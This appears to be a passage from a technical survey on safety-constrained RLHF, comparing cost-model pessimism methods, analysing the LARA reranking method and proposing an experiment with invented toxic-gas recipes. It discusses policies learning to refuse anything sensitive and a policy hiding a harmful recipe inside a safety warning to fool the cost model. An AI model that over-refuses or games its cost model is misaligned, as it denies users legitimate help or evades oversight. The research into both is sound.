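| Ensemble of cost models | Scarce data, where members disagree | Mistakes all members share | Number of spreads $k$ | Sound answers on unfamiliar topics | No |
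| Upper confidence bound (HC-RLHF) | Too few test prompts | Any error in the cost model | Confidence level | Answers with high or unusual estimated cost | No |
| Error bound for each response | Scarce data, if the assumed features are right | Consistent labelling mistakes | Factor $a$ | Sound answers unlike the training comparisons | No |
| Uniform margin | Average underestimation up to $m$, from any cause | Larger underestimation | Margin $m$ | Answers with high estimated cost, on any topic | No |
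| Tail constraints (RePO, RAD) | Safe answers offsetting harmful ones | Harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe | Tail share or weights; cap on $\lambda$ in RePO | Sound answers that the cost model scores as harmful | No |
| Corrected cost model | Errors that labellers can recognise | Harms that labellers miss | Labelling rule and threshold | Answers that a broad labelling rule calls unsafe | On XSTest, one setting per policy |

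An error bound for each response can be combined with a small margin. The bound handles unfamiliar topics, and the margin allows for some of the error that the bound misses. But each makes the policy refuse more, so the combination needs its own operating curve.

Evidence from a related setting supports the prediction that using a harm score alone leads to refusals on sensitive topics. *TRACE*, the 2026 paper on multi-turn attacks, replaced its three-part judge with a single harm score and removed the borderline prompts from training. The model learned to refuse whenever a topic looked remotely sensitive. The full judge prevents this by also penalising unwarranted refusals and vague answers. The experiment changed both the judge and the data, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

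### Changing the balance without retraining

Drawing an operating curve normally takes one training run per setting. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the July 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, needs no training of the policy at all:

1. Sample 20 responses from the model for each of 2,000 prompts, and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, weight each response by $e^{(r-\lambda C)/\beta}$ and estimate the average cost of the resulting policy.
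3. Search for the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit.
4. For each new request, sample 20 responses and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda C$.

The table shows what happened when the researchers tightened the limit for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Cost limit | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Average estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
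| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | – |

Raising the multiplier from zero to 17 lowered the average cost by only about one point. LARA can only choose among responses that the model already generates, and for some prompts all 20 may have a high cost. LARA also moves computation from training to use, since every request needs 20 responses instead of one.

LARA includes a form of pessimism. The researchers redraw the 2,000 calibration prompts at random 10,000 times, find $\lambda$ for each redraw, and use the 97.5th percentile, which takes about two minutes. They intend this to allow for differences between the calibration prompts and those that users send. But redrawing only shows how much $\lambda$ depends on which prompts were in the sample. It can't reveal a kind of request that none of the 2,000 represent.

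LARA also has a guarantee that the estimated $\lambda$ is close to the best one, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose rewards and costs lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\beta = 1$, and $\lambda$ is at most 2. With 20 responses per prompt, a single term in the bound on the error in average cost is about 18,000.

None of this addresses a wrong cost model, because LARA takes the reward and cost models as given. If the 20 responses include a refusal, a sound answer and the disguised harmful answer about cleaning products, no $\lambda$ makes LARA return the sound answer. Calibration can't detect the problem because it uses the same scores.

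LARA makes a wrong cost model easier to replace. After collecting new labels, a developer can retrain the cost model, rescore the 40,000 stored responses and find a new $\lambda$ without changing the policy. Replacing $C$ with an ensemble's pessimistic cost would be just as easy, though Chittepu and colleagues didn't try it.

Their evaluation leaves some doubt about how much LARA changes actual harm. On 1,024 test prompts, the released *Safe RLHF* scorers gave clearly different scores at $\lambda = 0$, the calibrated value of 0.6 and a high value of 2. GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, gave nearly the same scores at all three. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. If the judge doesn't separate the two qualities, its ratings would not show a trade-off between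 them.

That may be right, but the same judge's harmlessness scores did rise steadily with $\lambda$ for CD-Q, a method that steers the text token by token. Another possibility is that the cost model's distinctions among the 20 responses often don't correspond to real differences in harm. Human labels on a few hundred responses at each setting would help settle this, and could also be used to count refusals of benign requests, which the study didn't measure. Under both kinds of evaluation, *Safe RLHF* still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

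### An experiment to decide between the methods

A decisive experiment needs a true harm cost that researchers can compute exactly. They could teach a small model facts about invented substances, including recipes for fictional toxic gases. A response would count as harmful if it contained a recipe's full ingredients and quantities, which a program can check. Benign questions would cover which substances to keep apart, how to store them, or what happened in a fictional accident. Nobody could misuse the answers, but the policy could still hide a recipe inside a safety warning.

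The cost model should then be weak in known ways, with a separate version for each fault.

| Fault | How to create it | What should beat a uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Remove most comparisons about some of the substances | Ensembles, response bounds, new labels |
| Random noise | Flip a quarter of the labels | Tail constraints, more labels |
| Shared blind spot | Label every recipe phrased as a warning as safe | Only labels from the checking program |

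The main baseline is a single cost model with a margin. All methods need the same optimiser, learning rate and starting policy, since differences in these confounded several earlier comparisons with *Safe RLHF*. They also need the same total compute, so if one method uses five cost models, the baseline should get a larger cost model or longer training. A method that collects new labels should start with fewer, so that every method uses the same number in total.

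Each method needs at least five caution settings and three random seeds, so testing six methods against three faults takes at least 270 training runs. Starting from an already trained policy can shorten them. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* does this and needs only 20 more steps, less than an hour, to adjust the policy to a cost limit. Checkpoints from a single run can also give several points. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots refusal of benign and harmful prompts at successive checkpoints, though for one model the result was sensitive to the random seed. LARA could serve as a first screen, because researchers can rerank one stored set of responses with every method and setting. It applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning, so a method that passes the screen could still fail in training.

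The benign prompts should cover ordinary questions, alarming-sounding questions about familiar substances, and similar questions about substances that are rare in the cost model's data. A single average refusal rate would not show whether an ensemble refuses nearly everything in the last group. Researchers should use one set of prompts to tune each method to the same benign refusal rate, such as 2%, and a fresh set to measure unsafe compliance and benign refusals. Otherwise they would tend to pick settings that did well on the test prompts by chance.

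Measuring a 2% refusal rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 benign prompts. For unsafe compliance, around 430 harmful prompts per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5%. Detecting a difference between 6% and 5% takes about 8,100 prompts per method, which is feasible only because a program does the checking.

Invented recipes are simpler than real harms, about which careful judges can disagree, so the best methods would need a second test on real requests with expert labels. But the first test could rule out some methods. If an ensemble's curve matches the margin's even when scarce data is the only fault, disagreement between cost models isn't identifying harmful answers, and a developer would do better to spend the money on labels.
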